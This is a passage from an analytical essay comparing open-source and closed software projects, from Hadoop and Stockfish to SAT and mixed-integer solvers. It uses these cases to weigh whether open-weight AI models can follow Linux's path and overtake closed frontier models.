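Rossi's result is consistent with both percentages, because open products can be more innovative than closed ones even if most products of both kinds are unoriginal. Her experts compared the two groups, whereas the other researchers estimated only what share of open projects were original.

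None of these studies directly measured whether open software performed better than its closed competitors. The TUX web server set a performance record, but serving web pages was not a new function. All three studies could therefore miss open projects that took the lead by doing a familiar job better, including some that led after 2006.

### How open competitors affect closed companies

An unoriginal open project may still speed up progress by forcing its competitors to improve. It could also slow progress if a free product takes the revenue that would have funded a closed company's research. Bitzer and Schröder (2005) examined both possibilities in *The Impact of Entry and Competition by Open Source Software on Innovation*, using a mathematical model and some release dates.

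In the model, one software producer has a market to itself until a second one enters. Both then choose a higher level of technology than the first producer chose alone. This happens both when an open project challenges a company and when two open projects compete. But the model assumes producers compete on technology rather than price, so it largely leaves out the worry about lost revenue.

Bitzer and Schröder used the time between major releases as a rough measure of innovation, reasoning that customers will not upgrade unless the new version is better. They observed that the wait for a new version of Windows shrank from five years for Windows 95 to about one year for Windows XP in 2001, while Linux was growing. Most of these were desktop versions, though, and Linux competed with Microsoft mainly on servers. The next version, Windows Vista, did not reach businesses until November 2006, five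 years after XP, even though Linux had become a much stronger competitor by then.

Their example of Internet Explorer is more convincing, although they overstate part of it. They write that the time between major versions fell steadily while Microsoft was competing with Netscape, from 1995 to 1998, but their own dates give gaps of 3, 9, 14 and 11 months. The slowdown after Microsoft had won is much clearer. Version 6 came out in October 2001, three years after version 5, and Microsoft took another five years to release version 7.

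Firefox, an open-source browser, took about 5 percent of the market from Internet Explorer in six months of 2004. Internet Explorer 7 then added tabs, which Firefox already had. This fits the idea that an open project can push a closed company to resume development. But Netscape's browser was closed during most of its earlier contest with Internet Explorer, so competition seems to have mattered more than the licence.

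Bitzer and Schröder also looked at GNOME and KDE, two open-source desktop environments, which provide the windows and menus that people use on Linux. This is the one case in which neither competitor was closed, and both projects released new versions more often once they were competing. More releases do not necessarily mean more progress, and Bitzer and Schröder describe their evidence as only a first attempt.

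## Open projects that reached the technical frontier, 2006 to 2020

The surveys mostly measured whether open programs were new. For some kinds of software, people have also measured which program was better, or recorded when a closed system and its open counterpart each began working. These records are a fairer test of the claim that open projects only follow, if they include open projects that failed to catch up.

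### Hadoop and Kubernetes

In 2003 Google published the design of its file system, which cuts huge files into blocks and stores each block on several machines so that the file survives if one of them fails. In December 2004 it described MapReduce, which lets a programmer process those files by writing two functions. To count how often each word appears on the web, the "map" function emits a pair such as (whale, 1) for each word on a page, and the "reduce" function adds up the numbers for each word. MapReduce divides the work among thousands of computers and reruns any work a failed machine left unfinished. Google did not release the code for either system.

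Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella were writing an open-source web search engine that could not scale beyond a few machines. By mid-2005 they had working versions of Google's file system and MapReduce designs. Yahoo, which needed the same technology to compete with Google, hired Cutting in January 2006 and gave him a team. The code became a separate project called Hadoop, and by February 2008 Yahoo was using it to build its search index on more than 10,000 processor cores. Google had written its first version of MapReduce in early 2003, so Hadoop trailed by about two years as a prototype and five as a system that a large search company could rely on.

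Hadoop came close to matching Google's speed in sorting tests. In July 2008 Yahoo used Hadoop to sort a terabyte of data in 209 seconds, then the record. That November Google announced that it had done the same in 68 seconds on about 1,000 computers. Yahoo cut its time to 62 seconds the following May, but used nearly 1,500 machines. It also took 16 hours to sort a petabyte (a thousand terabytes), which Google had done in six.

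Hadoop fits the tail-lights argument well. Its developers later copied other systems that Google described, while Google was replacing MapReduce. The next big improvement came from Berkeley, where researchers began Spark, an open-source system, in 2009. Spark can keep the results of each step in memory, while Hadoop writes them to disk. In 2014 Spark sorted 100 terabytes in 23 minutes on 206 machines, compared with Hadoop's record from the year before of 72 minutes on 2,100 machines.

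Kubernetes took much longer to appear. Google had been using a closed system called Borg since about 2003 to assign programs to its computers and restart programs that crashed. In June 2014 it released Kubernetes, a new system its engineers had designed using lessons from Borg. Amazon dominated the business of renting out computers, and a shared system would make it easier for customers to move their programs to Google. Version 1.0, released in July 2015, supported groups of up to 100 machines, while a typical Borg group had about 10,000.

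About a decade after Borg, Google gave away a successor, Kubernetes, because that helped it sell something else. Outsiders had not caught up with Borg on their own. Berkeley researchers had already released Mesos, an open system with a similar purpose that Twitter used, but it lost most of its users to Kubernetes.

### Deep-learning frameworks

A deep-learning framework is a library for building and training neural networks. Its most useful job is to work out how each weight affects the network's error. Take a network with a single weight *w* that multiplies its input *x*, and let the error be (*wx* − *y*)², where *y* is the right answer. The error changes with the weight at a rate of

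2*x*(*wx* − *y*).

If *x* is 3, *w* is 2 and *y* is 5, the rate is 6, so training should make *w* a little smaller. Real networks have billions of weights in many layers, and nobody could derive the formulas by hand each time they changed the design, so the framework derives them automatically.

Open machine-learning code was at the technical frontier almost from the start. A Swiss research institute released Torch in 2002, and a group at the University of Montreal began Theano in 2007. Google's closed framework, DistBelief, built in 2011, could spread training over far more machines than the academic tools could. But the network that persuaded most researchers to take up deep learning ran on two graphics cards. It was the University of Toronto's winning entry in a 2012 image-recognition contest, and its main author, Alex Krizhevsky, published the code.

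Google replaced DistBelief with TensorFlow, which it released as open source in November 2015. Facebook released PyTorch, a descendant of Torch, in early 2017. Both companies benefited because new researchers arrived already trained on their tools, and because they could run outside experiments without rewriting them. A contributor could add one new type of layer and check it against a simple numerical calculation. OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, said in January 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch.

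No closed framework has been clearly ahead since then, although the companies keep important software private both above and below the framework. Nvidia owns the libraries that make its chips fast, and each leading laboratory has its own code for very large training runs. The frameworks also show that companies in an industry can share their tools without sharing what they make with them.

### Stockfish and a billion test games

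Chess programs, usually called engines, are unusually easy to compare because they can play each other. The Elo system turns the results into ratings. If one engine's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 120 points means an expected score of 67 percent.

Commercial chess engines led in the years around 2010, first Rybka and then Houdini and Komodo. Stockfish, which Marco Costalba had started in 2008 from an older open engine, was strong but usually behind. Early in 2013 Gary Linscott wrote Fishtest, a system that tests proposed changes to Stockfish on volunteers' computers. When a programmer submits a change, often only a few lines long, Fishtest sends the old and new versions to these computers, which play them against each other and return the results.

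It takes a great many games because most useful changes are tiny. A version that is 2 Elo points stronger should score about 50.29 percent. If 60 percent of games are draws, the standard deviation of one result is about 0.32 points, and the average of *n* games has a standard error of 0.32/√*n*. For the advantage of 0.0029 points per game to be twice that error,

*n* = (2 × 0.32 / 0.0029)² ≈ 49,000 games.

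Fishtest saves time with a sequential probability ratio test. As games finish, it compares how likely the results would be if the change added a certain number of rating points with how likely they would be if it added none. The test can stop once the results are about 19 times as likely under one assumption as under the other, so bad changes usually fail early.

Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)* reports that the engine gained 120 Elo points in Fishtest's first 12 months. *Stockfish Progression*, an undated analysis on Adam's CC Pages, reports that more than 900 developers and testers had contributed to over 15,000 tests when it was written. The tests had used 600 years of processor time, or about two weeks each.

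Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, did not expect much from Stockfish's distributed testing. In *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, a forum thread from the system's early days, he pointed out that anyone could buy a couple of cheap servers and run 100,000 games a day. He thought the hard part was that "somebody will have to come up with bright ideas". He was partly right. In *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, another forum user, Kai Laskos, calculated that Stockfish was gaining about 10 points a month, but added that Komodo and Houdini had almost kept up. Their developers could also read the results of Stockfish's tests, so in this case the closed projects could follow the open one.

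Stockfish lost two close finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2013, first to Houdini and then to Komodo. In May 2014 it beat Komodo 35.5 to 28.5. Commercial engines won three of the next four seasons, and open engines won every season from 2018 on. A hobbyist rating list by SCCT (2021) put Stockfish 13 at 3,604 points and the latest Houdini and Komodo it had tested at 3,471, which gives Stockfish an expected score of 68 percent against them. This somewhat overstates Stockfish's lead, since Houdini had not had a new version for several years.

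Later versions of Stockfish depended on testing on a scale that a small company was unlikely to match. For version 15, the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept 200, about 1.5 percent. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year. If the games were of similar length, that was 27 times as many as Houdart's two servers would have played.

### Leela Chess Zero

In December 2017 Google's DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess given only the rules. Its neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores those suggestions and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays many games against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict both the moves chosen by the search and the final results, which improves the next round of games.

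DeepMind trained AlphaZero for nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the training games and another 64 to train the network. Playing the games alone took 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on one chip. AlphaZero beat Stockfish convincingly, but DeepMind released neither the program nor the weights.

Linscott announced an open version, Leela Chess Zero, in January 2018. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the project aimed to follow the method in DeepMind's papers using volunteers' computers. These downloaded the latest network, played games with it and uploaded the results, which a central server used to train the next network. Home computers suit this work because the games are independent and take little space to send. Training a language model on scattered computers is harder because the machines must keep combining their updates to the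 same weights.

After about two months of training, Leela had a rating of about 2,700 on good hardware, as Silver (2018) reported in *Leela Chess Zero*. That is the level of a strong grandmaster but far below the best engines. In May 2019 it beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the championship final, as DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, announced in a Twitter post listed by the Chessprogramming wiki. Volunteers had therefore produced an engine that could beat the best conventional one about 17 months after AlphaZero was announced. AlphaZero never played Leela, so nobody knows exactly when Leela caught up with it, but the Stockfish that Leela beat was stronger than the versions AlphaZero had faced.

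Stockfish regained the lead by adopting a neural network of its own. Yu Nasu had designed a network for Japanese chess that was small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, and Stockfish's developers added one like it in time for the championship's 19th season, in 2020. They later trained it on positions that Leela had evaluated, and had more than 100 billion of them available by version 18. This is a form of distillation, with one open project as the teacher and another as the student. Stockfish plays better than Leela because it combines its network with a much faster search, so copying one component from another system need not limit overall strength.

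By then DeepMind had moved on to other problems and Houdini's development had stopped, but the open engines kept improving. In 2024 the Stockfish project reported its ninth consecutive first place in the championship's main league. Version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18, according to its release announcement.

### Satisfiability solvers

Two similar-looking kinds of mathematical software have had opposite histories. A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, and looks for values that meet all of them. If the conditions are "*a* or *b*", "not *a*, or *b*" and "not *b*, or *c*", setting *b* and *c* to true meets all three. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, and industrial problems can have millions of variables. Chip designers use these solvers to check that a circuit can never produce a wrong result.

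Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which university researchers developed and published in the 1990s. The solver guesses values one at a time, working out what follows from each, until it reaches a contradiction. It then identifies the guesses responsible and adds a condition that rules out that combination.

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, reran old winners of solver competitions on the same computers, which removes the effect of faster hardware. Out of 400 problems from the 2022 competition, a solver from 1997 solved 7, Chaff (2001) solved 47, the 2006 version of MiniSat solved 147, and the 2021 winner, based on a solver called Kissat, solved 284. Closed solvers sometimes led in the early years. BerkMin, which Biere and colleagues had only as an executable file, solved 77 problems, more than any older solver they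 ran. Open academic solvers passed it within about two years.

*The International SAT Solver Competitions*, by Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues, reports that most entrants have been academics, although Intel entered its own solver, Eureka, several times. Teams had to make their source code available for research to win an award, so each year's winner became the next year's starting point. A special contest for small modifications of MiniSat let students compete without writing a whole solver. In 2024 Kissat won all three gold medals in the main track, and the runners-up were descendants of its earlier versions, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*.

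The 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a separate program that simplifies problems by finding symmetries in them. The combination solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). Mallob, an open solver running on 32 processor cores, solved 300 with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

The source-code rule also makes the open lead look more certain than it is, because a company with a better secret solver could not enter the main contest. The organisers accepted executable files in 2012 to attract such companies, as Balint, Belov and colleagues explain in *Overview and Analysis of the SAT Challenge 2012 Solver Competition*. But Biere and colleagues list an academic solver, Glucose, as that year's winner. Open solvers lead among those tested publicly, and there is no good evidence that a better closed one exists.

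### Mixed-integer optimization

A mixed-integer solver finds the cheapest plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. An electricity company might use one to decide which power stations to switch on. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. If the answer is to run 2.4 stations, it splits the problem into two smaller ones, one with at most 2 stations and one with at least 3. It keeps splitting, and abandons any branch that cannot beat the best plan found so far. Good solvers also use many techniques to simplify the problem, tighten its limits and find decent plans early.

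Commercial solvers have led here for decades. Mittelmann (2026), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, compares solvers on 240 standard problems. He averages the solving times *c*ᵢ with a shifted geometric mean,

(∏(*c*ᵢ + 10))^(1/*N*) − 10,

where *N* is the number of problems. Adding 10 seconds keeps very easy problems from having too much influence. In the latest results, COPT, from the Chinese company Cardinal Operations, averaged 101 seconds. The open solver HiGHS took 7.36 times as long and SCIP, another open one, 9.93 times. COPT solved 219 of the problems, HiGHS 162 and SCIP 136.

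The real gap may be larger, because the American company Gurobi withdrew from the comparison in August 2024. In Mittelmann's 2023 results, Gurobi's solver was 1.54 times as fast as COPT and 8.83 times as fast as HiGHS. IBM and FICO had already removed their solvers in 2018, after Gurobi used Mittelmann's figures in misleading advertisements. HiGHS also fell further behind COPT between 2023 and 2026, from 5.7 times slower to 7.4 times slower, although the two tests used different computers.

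HiGHS's developers have plenty of ideas to add, but most bring small gains. Turner (2026) lists a year's changes in *A parallel MIP solver for HiGHS!*, and most of them made the solver between 0 and 3 percent faster. If every change had reached the top of its estimated range, HiGHS would have become about 24 percent faster. At that rate it would need more than nine years to reach COPT's current speed. The developers hope to gain another factor of 2.5 by letting several processor cores search at once, which would shorten this to about five years if COPT did not improve. Commercial solvers have had this ability for many years, but HiGHS gained it only in 2026. Turner also complains that small changes to the main loop affect many problems, which makes contributions harder to separate than in a chess engine.

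Secrecy explains some of the commercial lead, but probably not most of it. Cardinal Operations launched COPT in 2019 without access to its competitors' code and was close behind Gurobi four years later. Gurobi's founders, who had worked on IBM's solver before IBM acquired it, presented their first results in 2008 after nine months of programming. A few very experienced people seem able to build a leading solver quickly, and customers with expensive planning problems seem willing to pay enough for companies to employ them. HiGHS relies on a university team and outside money, including, according to its newsletter, a grant from the Breakthrough Energy Foundation and a contract with Britain's electricity system operator.

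Nvidia, which has a different motive, has recently changed part of this picture with cuOpt, an open solver that runs on the graphics chips Nvidia sells. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) measures how far each solver's best plan is from the best known one, averaged over ten minutes, so lower scores are better. In March cuOpt scored 0.0887 on a small Nvidia system, against an average of 0.0132 for three commercial solvers. By October it had improved to 0.0088, better than the commercial average of 0.0122. It was still much worse at proving that a plan was the best possible, which it did for 86 of 233 problems, against a commercial average of 180.

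### What the leading projects had in common

| Closed system | Open counterpart | Lag | Main funder | What a contributor could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's file system and MapReduce | Hadoop | 2 years to a prototype, 5 to large-scale use | Yahoo | A component or a fix |
| Google's Borg | Kubernetes | About 10 years | Google | Support for a new cloud or storage system |
| Google's DistBelief | Torch, Theano, then TensorFlow and PyTorch | None for most uses, longer for very large runs | Universities, then Google and Facebook | A new type of layer |
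| Houdini and Komodo | Stockfish | First title in 2014, steady lead from 2018 | Volunteers | A few lines of code, or computer time |
| AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero | About 17 months to beat Stockfish | Volunteers | Games played at home |
| BerkMin and Intel's Eureka | MiniSat, then Kissat | Ahead since about 2005 | Universities | One technique |
| Gurobi and COPT | HiGHS and SCIP | Still 7 to 10 times slower than COPT | Universities and grants | A technique worth a few percent |

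Open projects sometimes lead rather than follow. Stockfish and the SAT solvers overtook closed programs and stayed ahead, and the early frameworks had few earlier projects to follow. In each case, people could tell objectively and with little effort whether a change was an improvement. They could make small changes without rewriting the rest, and the important methods were public. Someone also paid for the work or donated the computing power. LLVM and Postgres had similar advantages, and universities supported the original research.

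These conditions are not enough if competitors have much more money, as is the case with mixed-integer solvers. HiGHS's developers have an excellent objective test and many published methods, and they can add improvements one at a time. But customers pay HiGHS's competitors well, whereas few people would pay much for a slightly better chess engine. An open project may need a funder who can match its closed competitors' spending, which was not very high in chess.

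Seven cases cannot establish any of this. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example. The cases are also not independent, since three of the closed systems in the table were Google's, a fourth was DeepMind's AlphaZero, and Linscott started both Fishtest and Leela. All seven are well-documented projects whose outcomes were known before anyone looked for what they had in common. The conditions are best used as questions to ask about open AI models, beginning with whether an outsider can afford to test an improvement.

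## The Linux comparison applied to AI, from 2023

For a few weeks in the spring of 2023, it looked as though anyone with a good home computer could test an improvement to a language model. Meta announced a family of models called LLaMA on 24 February and shared the weights only with approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. By 18 March a Stanford team had trained LLaMA to follow instructions, and a programmer had it running at a usable speed on a MacBook.

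### The Google memorandum

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, thought this threatened his employer. He circulated a memorandum inside the company in early April, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked copy on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. A moat is an advantage that protects a company from competitors for a long time. Sernau's argument was roughly this:

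1. Outsiders can improve a capable model in less than a day for about $100.
2. The improvements accumulate, because each person can build on the last.
3. Many people quickly improving small models will get further than a company slowly training huge ones.
4. Secrecy will not protect the company, because its researchers keep leaving for competitors.
5. Open models will therefore overtake those of Google and OpenAI.

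The first premise rested on a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Each layer of a network stores its weights in a large table, *W*. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in the table. LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns a correction made by multiplying two much thinner tables:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. The 8 is the correction's rank, which limits how complicated a change it can make. Sernau pointed out that this limit loosens as people add more corrections. For example, a hundred corrections of rank 8 can add up to one of rank 800.

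Sernau's evidence came from models that people had built on LLaMA in the previous month. Vicuna cost $300 to train. Its developers reported that it matched Google's chatbot, Bard, but Sernau considered their test suspect because another AI model had done the grading. Koala, from Berkeley, cost $100. When people compared its answers with ChatGPT's, they preferred Koala's or had no preference more than half the time.

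These results depended on two models that the outsiders had not made, LLaMA and ChatGPT. Meta had pretrained LLaMA, and Vicuna's developers distilled ChatGPT by training Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Later in May, the Berkeley group behind Koala published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which reported that such models picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its abilities. Human raters liked their answers, but the models gained little on tasks that the copied conversations did not cover. The paper concluded that open developers needed better pretrained models. That undermines the third premise, because outsiders could not do pretraining in an evening.

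Sernau's software precedents, Chrome and Android, do not support his conclusion very well either. Google controls both, and he cited them to show how much a company gains by owning the platform others build on. He thought Meta had gained an advantage because it could put the improvements to LLaMA into its own products.

Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, revived the memorandum in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model. In *We Have No Moat*, Zemlin (2025) wrote that the lead of closed models had shrunk to 24 hours. His example was Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. Hugging Face released an open version a day later, but he admitted that it was not yet comparable, and it ran on o1, one of OpenAI's closed models. Hugging Face had quickly copied the ordinary software around the model but still needed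 OpenAI for the model itself.

### Zuckerberg and Luttig

Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, is the best-known statement of the Linux comparison. He wrote that Linux emerged when companies were each investing heavily in their own closed versions of Unix. It first attracted users because it was cheap and they could modify it, and in his account it later became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix. He argued that AI was on the same path, since Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of closed models and Llama 3 was competitive with the best. He predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025.

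The historical premise is partly wrong, because Linux had displaced much of commercial Unix before it could match Solaris's tools for examining a running system and protecting stored data. The second premise extrapolates from two generations of one company's models, and a developer that is catching up may match the leaders without passing them.

The letter also doesn't explain how openness would make Llama better than its competitors. Zuckerberg wrote that if Meta alone used Llama, nobody else would develop tools, efficiency improvements and chip support for it, and it would do no better than the closed versions of Unix. Such work makes a model cheaper and more convenient to use, and he reported that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Meta still had to train any more capable successor itself. Linux users, by contrast, could improve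 the kernel as well as build tools around it.

His account of Meta's motives is more convincing. Meta did not sell access to models, so it lost little revenue by giving them away, and it did not want to depend on a competitor's AI the way it already depended on Apple's phones. These are reasons to fund a model good enough to keep Meta independent, but not necessarily the best model. Closed models kept the lead in 2025, and Meta later changed its strategy.

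The venture investor John Luttig made the opposite forecast in a 2024 essay, *The Future of Foundation Models is Closed-Source*. A foundation model is a large general model that people adapt to many uses. Luttig argued that most of the value in AI would come from the most capable models, and that building them would take ever more computing power and data, both of which tend to be concentrated in a few companies. Companies that give their models away would find the expense increasingly hard to justify. He concluded that the leading models would be closed, and that open ones would be used where a smaller, less capable model that customers can configure is enough.

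Luttig accepted that a free model could be good marketing or commoditize a complement, but he expected the cost of models to outgrow those benefits. This is the weakest step in his argument, because it depends on how much each sponsor gains from its other products. Google, for example, has paid for Android for two decades without charging for it.

His view of how developers reach the frontier has since gained some support. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes frontier developers in 2026 as accumulating many small and medium gains, which favours organisations that can expand without losing quality. Stockfish also improved through many small gains, but its developers could test each one separately on volunteers' computers. Gains in a frontier model depend on the company's own chips, data and training software, so an outsider cannot easily add one.

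### The argument in 2026

Ben Lorica, who writes about data and AI, watched Linux displace Solaris and expects open models to prevail in a similar way, though he does not assume they will be the best. In *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, Lorica (2026) argues that most work needs only a good enough model, that open models already qualify and cost much less, and that companies want control over technology they depend on. Cloud providers and chipmakers also profit when good models are widely available, so he expects them to keep investing.

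He cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes requests from applications to many different models. In August 2026 open models handled 56 percent of its tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, up from 7 percent the previous December. They accounted for only 14 percent of estimated spending. Closed models therefore received 86 percent of the money for 44 percent of the tokens, and cost nearly eight times as much per token:

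(86 / 44) / (14 / 56) ≈ 7.8.

This difference arises partly because companies send routine work to cheap models and keep the expensive ones for harder tasks. A single gateway's customers may also be unrepresentative. Still, the usage figure supports Lorica, and the spending figure supports Luttig, who had predicted that the most capable models would capture most of the value. Lorica himself acknowledges that open models could turn out like Android, with most of the users, while closed ones, like the iPhone, make most of the profit.

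Neither outcome would mean that open models lead, and Lorica's argument works best if users stop caring who does.

InfoWorld's column *How much will openness matter to AI?* argues that open source dominates when everyone needs a technology and nobody wants to compete on it. Operating systems reached that stage, so companies such as Google and Amazon shared the upkeep of Linux and competed on search and cloud services. In AI, the columnist expects open models to become a shared foundation, while the money goes to closed products built on top, such as specialised agents and exclusive datasets.

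The rule fits LLVM and the deep-learning frameworks well. It also fits mixed-integer optimization, where companies want to compete and closed solvers lead. Cause and effect are hard to separate for Linux, because Sun was still competing on its operating system in 2005, and doing so may have become pointless partly because Linux was free. The rule fails for chess engines, where developers compete only on playing strength and open developers took the lead. It seems to describe when companies will pay for open software and is less informative about what volunteers can do.

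The frontier model fairly clearly does not yet meet the rule's condition that nobody wants to compete on it, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all compete to have the most capable model. Older and smaller models may already meet that condition.

### Why a user's fix does not reach the next model

The comparison has other problems that would remain even if training were cheap. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) discussed them early on. The paper is mainly about misuse, but it also explains why the benefits of open-source software might not carry over to AI models. Finding a flaw in a model takes a lot of time and resources, the fix is often neither obvious nor easy, and the developer cannot ensure that people who have copied the model will adopt the fix.

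A Linux user who fixes the driver for a network card can send in the patch, and the next version will work for everyone with that card. If an open-weight model gives a wrong answer, the user can fine-tune it on correct examples, but fine-tuning changes many weights that the model also uses for other answers. The developer also cannot review the change by reading it.

Two good fixes may also stop working when someone combines them. Take a tiny model with two weights, both equal to 1, that computes

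*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

One user finds that the inputs (1, 1) give 2 when the answer should be 3. The smallest correction adds 0.5 to each weight. Another user, starting from the original model, finds that (1, 0) gives 1 when it should give 1.5, and corrects this by adding 0.5 to the first weight. Each fix works alone, but applying both makes the weights 2 and 1.5, so the first user gets 3.5 instead of 3 and the second gets 2 instead of 1.5.

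Programmers have tools that flag when two people have edited the same line, but model developers have no comparable tool to show that two sets of weight changes will interfere. Averaging several fine-tuned versions sometimes works, but developers have to test the result to find out. Sernau's second premise is more likely to hold when people work in a chain, each starting from the previous person's version, whereas Linux developers can work in parallel.

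The fixes are lost when the developer pretrains a new model, because its weights bear no relation to the old ones. Sernau saw this problem and thought it was a reason to retrain rarely, but developers kept retraining because the new models were much better. The developer could still add a user's training examples to the next model's data, but couldn't reuse the weights the user changed.

*Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that open weights let outsiders inspect only the finished product. David Siegel's essay in Fortune describes closed models as oracles that their users may not examine. The paper argues that open-weight models often leave researchers in a similar position, because without the training data and methods they can only observe what a model does. This is a little too strong, since researchers with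 the weights can also study the calculations inside the model. But they still cannot trace a fault to the data that caused it, which someone would need to do to prevent it next time.

### Who sees the mistakes

Closed laboratories usually run their models on their own servers, so they can see which requests fail, which answers users reject and how people rephrase a question after a bad answer. Where their terms allow it, they can use this data to train the next model. The users of an open-weight model are spread across many hosting companies and private machines, so its developer may never learn how most people use it. Tan and colleagues note that usage data stays with each host, and that unclear copyright, complicated licences and uncertainty about which country's laws apply make it risky to share.

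Open-source software developers also knew little about their users, and the Linux developers did not even know how many they had. This mattered less than it does in AI because users who found a bug could describe it precisely and often fix it. A model's failures are harder to describe individually, and a developer may need thousands of examples to see a pattern.

The disadvantage is smaller in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers to many problems automatically and so train on them without any users. Several open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, also run their own chatbots and collect data as closed companies do. But they do not get data when people use their models elsewhere, which openness encourages.

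Closed laboratories may learn from open-source programmers. Many of these programmers now work with closed coding agents, partly because a subscription costs much less than paying for each request through an open tool. As they correct the agent and explain what they want, they produce detailed examples of good programming. Tan and colleagues describe this as unpaid data work that can help a closed company while the programmer contributes to a public project.

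Some evidence suggests that open developers learn from their users. Jamison and Yu (2026) studied models on Hugging Face and estimated that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. They argue that developers share mainly because people who build applications on an open model generate knowledge that its owner can use to improve the next generation. That knowledge could replace some of the missing usage data. But Jamison and Yu inferred this benefit from a mathematical model of developers' choices, which assumes that companies release models because it is eventually profitable. If a company released one for prestige or to weaken a competitor, they may have wrongly attributed its decision to learning from users.

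### A cost for every answer

Once a program exists, people can usually run it on computers they already own, at almost no extra cost. A large AI model needs expensive chips every time it answers. If a server costs *H* dollars an hour and can produce *Q* million tokens an hour at full capacity, and its owner uses a share *u* of that capacity, then

cost per million tokens = *H* / (*uQ*).

Suppose the server costs $20 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens in that time. At full use, a million tokens cost $2. A company that uses only 5 percent of the capacity pays $40 per million. If a closed service charges $10 per million, the company has to use more than 20 percent of its server's capacity before the free model is cheaper. A large provider can combine requests from thousands of customers and keep its chips busy most of the time.

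Lambert (2026) therefore argues in *How open model ecosystems compound* that open models are almost always more expensive for customers who want to use AI without developing anything themselves. Lorica's figures suggest that this is overstated. Several companies can host the same open model, combine their customers' requests and compete on price. Lorica cites a comparison in which an open model cost about a fifth as much per completed task as two Anthropic models. Lambert's claim is more convincing for companies that run their own servers but have little work for them.

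Competition between hosts helps customers but not necessarily the developer. A closed laboratory earns money each time someone uses its model. When another company hosts an open model, that company receives the payment and sees the usage data. The developer gets a share only if its licence or a separate agreement provides for one.

### What open developers do share

Developers of open AI models still exchange some improvements, mostly between organisations. The Linux Foundation's *DeepSeek Proves It* recounts how, in early 2025, DeepSeek used reasoning examples from its R1 model to fine-tune smaller models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, then released the results. Meta and Alibaba could then study improved versions of their own models. DeepSeek did not send them a patch, as a Linux contributor would, but its release showed how much the examples helped.

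Published methods may be more valuable than the variants. Lambert cites two recent studies, from Ai2 and the research group Epoch AI, which estimate that about 80 percent of the computing power behind a leading model goes into research and development. By this rough estimate, a laboratory with 100 units of computing power would spend 80 on experiments and 20 on training the final model. If reports from other laboratories let it skip a quarter of its experiments, it would save 20 units, as much as the final training run uses.

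Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories already benefit in this way, because they publish detailed technical reports and learn from one another's results. He calls this the closest equivalent to open-source software possible with language models. Each laboratory still builds its own model, however, whereas Linux developers work on a shared product. Lambert does not expect the laboratories to settle on a common base model soon, because each is changing its hardware, data and software together to keep up with the frontier.

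The sharing is also incomplete. Companies often improve open training tools privately, so the public versions fall behind. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and Lambert knows of no truly open recipe for doing this at large scale on models that use only some of their weights for each token. Closed laboratories can also read the published reports, though they probably gain less from them if they are already ahead.

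Fully open models give programmers more of what they expect from source code. Someone who finds bad training data can remove it, retrain the model and propose the change to the developers. Few prominent releases allow this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open models came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium, however, has released a model with its weights, data and training code. Developers who want their own version of a conventional open-source program can start from a copy, but when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wanted an open-source equivalent of DeepSeek's model, it started a project called OpenSeek to rebuild it, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Advocate Argues DeepSeek is 'a Movement'*.

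Fully open projects have sometimes reached the frontier in narrower fields. Tan and colleagues report that the image generator Stable Diffusion, the image-text model OpenCLIP and similar community models matched or outperformed comparable closed models when they came out. One of the paper's co-authors works with LAION, the non-profit group that assembled much of the data, so this is partly the group's account of its own success. But the examples show that an open project can reach the frontier without user feedback.

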